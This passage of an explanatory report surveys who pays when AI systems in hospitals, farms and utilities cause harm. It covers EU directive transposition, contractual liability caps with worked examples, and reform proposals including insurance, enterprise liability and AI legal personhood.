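EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to a governing party's press release, SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) confirms that the law applies from 9 December. So at least four of the 27 countries had adopted laws by the start of December, and others may have done so since August. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient can't enforce the directive directly against a private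 company, though judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

The national laws will differ on points that matter to an injured patient. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order a company to create new documents from information it already has. Finland's draft only lets courts decide how a company presents existing evidence, and doesn't allow fines to enforce an order. But Finland wouldn't let a manufacturer argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany, Denmark and at least seven other countries would.

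In Germany, experts disagreed about whether victims should be able to demand evidence before they sue. Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that the federation of consumer organisations wanted this right. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, saw little practical need for it, because a company that expects a court to order disclosure has a reason to hand over evidence that might discourage a hopeless claim. His argument is weaker for a patient who can't afford to start a lawsuit. The final law also requires the authorities that monitor product safety to disclose relevant information.

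In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of information about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. It would have applied to operating bodies as well as providers. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. EU law therefore helps an injured patient prove a claim against the provider, but a claim against the hospital depends on national law.

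### A claim for £1,000,000

Suppose a court awards the ward 3 patient £1,000,000 and finds the invented hospital's trust and its provider equally at fault. Under English law, each is liable to him for the whole sum, so he can collect it from either and leave them to divide the cost. But their contract caps the provider's contribution to any claim at £200,000. If the trust pays the patient and asks the provider for half, the trust gets back £200,000 and bears the remaining £800,000.

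The patient never agreed to the cap, so it doesn't reduce what he can claim from the provider. If he sued under the EU directive, no contract could limit the provider's liability to him, and the hospital's share of the fault wouldn't reduce it. If he collects from the provider first, the cap may not protect the provider. That depends on whether the contract obliges the trust to reimburse the provider for anything above £200,000 or only limits what the trust can claim.

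| Situation | Patient receives | Hospital bears | Provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | £1,000,000 | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| Cap, and the hospital pays first | £1,000,000 | £800,000 | £200,000 |
| Cap, and the provider pays first | £1,000,000 | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| Cap with a duty to reimburse, and the provider pays first | £1,000,000 | £800,000 | £200,000 |
| The hospital pays first, and the provider is bankrupt | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 | Nothing |

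Some American states make each defendant pay only its own share, so the patient there would have to collect £500,000 from each and would lose half his compensation if the provider was bankrupt.

A cap on the provider's liability can also make accidents more likely. Suppose the provider expects one such injury a year among all its customers, and could prevent it by spending £300,000 a year on keeping records of special skills. If it had to pay £500,000 for each injury, prevention would save it money. With its share capped at £200,000, it would save money by leaving the software as it is, even though each injury would cost the customer £800,000. A hospital may still accept a cap in return for a lower price, but it should compare the discount with the extra risk.

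Mello advises hospitals to use their contracts to make AI developers carry a fair share of liability, and to negotiate over disclaimers that shift it to users. In 2024 she thought hospitals were in a strong bargaining position because so many companies wanted to sell to them. A small hospital that already depends on one supplier for its records may find that supplier less willing to negotiate. At the least, the trust needs insurance for £800,000 rather than £500,000, and should check that its policy covers decisions made by AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

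### Losses on farms and at utilities

A farmer is usually worse placed than a patient to recover losses, because he is the provider's customer and the liability cap in their contract applies to him. Suppose an AI manager shuts down the fans in a dairy shed and 200 cows worth £2,000 each die. Under the EU directive, the farmer can't claim for the £400,000 herd because he uses it only for work. If he sues under a contract that caps the provider's liability at a year's fee of £15,000, he bears £385,000 of the loss unless he has insurance. A lost harvest is harder to value than a dead cow, because the farmer has to show how much would have grown with better watering.

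A farmer can be sued over contaminated food even if he took every precaution. If his AI manager sends milk from a cow on antibiotics to the dairy, and a child with an allergy falls ill, the child's family can claim from the farm as the manufacturer of the milk. The farmer might recover some of the money from the AI provider. But dairies mix milk from many farms, so the family may be unable to prove which farm the contaminated milk came from. Because the dairy is a business, it would have to claim for a tanker of spoiled milk under its contract with the farm.

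A utility's failure can cause small losses to many people. If 100,000 households each lose £50 in a power cut, the total is £5 million, but few would sue for £50. Regulators can deal with this better than courts. In Britain, water and electricity companies have to make fixed payments to customers after some long interruptions, and customers don't have to prove negligence.

Courts have often limited claims against whoever caused a power cut, partly because the total could be enormous. *Spartan Steel v Martin*, an English case from 1973, involved contractors who damaged a cable and cut off a factory's power. The factory recovered £368 for metal spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but not the £1,767 it would have earned from four more batches. During New York's 1977 blackout, a 77-year-old tenant fell on dark stairs in his building and sued the power company. The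 state's highest court rejected his claim even though the company had been grossly negligent, because the landlord, not the tenant, was its customer for the stair lighting.

The EU directive counts water, gas and electricity as products. A household could therefore claim without proving negligence if contaminated water made someone ill or a power surge destroyed the fridge. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that the French network operator Enedis was a producer of electricity because it changed the voltage. A claim over a power cut would probably have to rely on other law, since the company has supplied nothing that could be defective.

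### Proposals for new rules

In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and a limit of €2 million for death or injury. The operator would then pay for harm even if nobody was at fault, as in the case of the wrong entry in the training database. The patient would know whom to sue, and the trust could try to recover the money from the provider.

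Hospitals could be discouraged from using a safer AI manager if they were strictly liable for the harm it caused but liable for human managers' mistakes only when someone was negligent. Suppose human managers cause 12 injuries a year, four of them through negligence, and an AI manager with its supervisors would cause six. At £1 million per injury, the hospital would pay £4 million with human managers and £6 million with the AI manager, despite half as many injuries. The human system is cheaper for the hospital only because eight injured patients get nothing. New Zealand avoids the distinction by compensating people for injuries caused by medical treatment, whether or not anyone was at fault.

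Compulsory insurance would work with either rule and would protect patients if a provider went bankrupt. Britain chose this approach for self-driving cars in a 2018 law, under which the insurer pays the injured person first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Insurers could also refuse to cover a hospital that never practised its fallback. But they rely on accidents happening independently, and an update that caused one £1 million injury at each of 500 hospitals would produce £500 million of claims at once. The state might have to cover losses above a certain amount, as it effectively does already for public hospitals.

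Shared-enterprise liability would treat the companies behind an AI system as a single defendant. David Vladeck, an American law professor, suggested something like it for driverless cars in 2014. The ward 3 patient could claim from the group without proving whether the language model, the staffing software or the database connection was at fault. The companies would have to divide the cost among themselves, and they know far more than he does about who did what. But a small firm that supplied a harmless component could have to pay for a large firm's mistake, so the rule would need a way to exclude such firms.

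One radical proposal is to make the AI system itself liable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can grant separately, without deciding whether an AI is conscious. It compares AI agents to ships. If a ship causes harm and its owner doesn't appear in court, the court can seize the ship and sell it to pay for the harm. Similarly, a court could seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software. The proposal is mainly for agents without an identifiable owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies.

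A ship is valuable, though, and its owner can't keep a copy, as an AI system's owner could. If the law made the invented hospital's AI manager solely liable and the trust gave it an account with £50,000 in it, the patient would get 5 per cent of his compensation, and the trust and provider would pay nothing more. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial legal persons in this way to shield themselves from liability. The law could require the AI to hold enough money or insurance to cover claims, but the patient's protection would then come from that money or insurance, and he would gain little from the AI's legal personhood as long as its owner was known.

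Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, prefers to find an owner for the AI system. He expects some people to hide or give up ownership of profitable systems to avoid tax and regulation. If such a system runs on a server that only one organisation uses, he would assign it to that organisation. If it runs on a shared cloud service, he would assign it to the first person to gain control of it, and the government would offer a reward if nobody wanted it. This might work for tax, which is Fagan's main concern, but few people would volunteer to own a system if they also had to pay a £1,000,000 injury claim.

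The company named in a hospital's contract for an AI manager may be a subsidiary with almost no assets, which ordinary company law already allows. This is a more realistic danger than the AI manager losing its owner, which is unlikely. Before signing, the hospital trust can ask the parent company to guarantee the subsidiary's debts and to show proof of its insurance.
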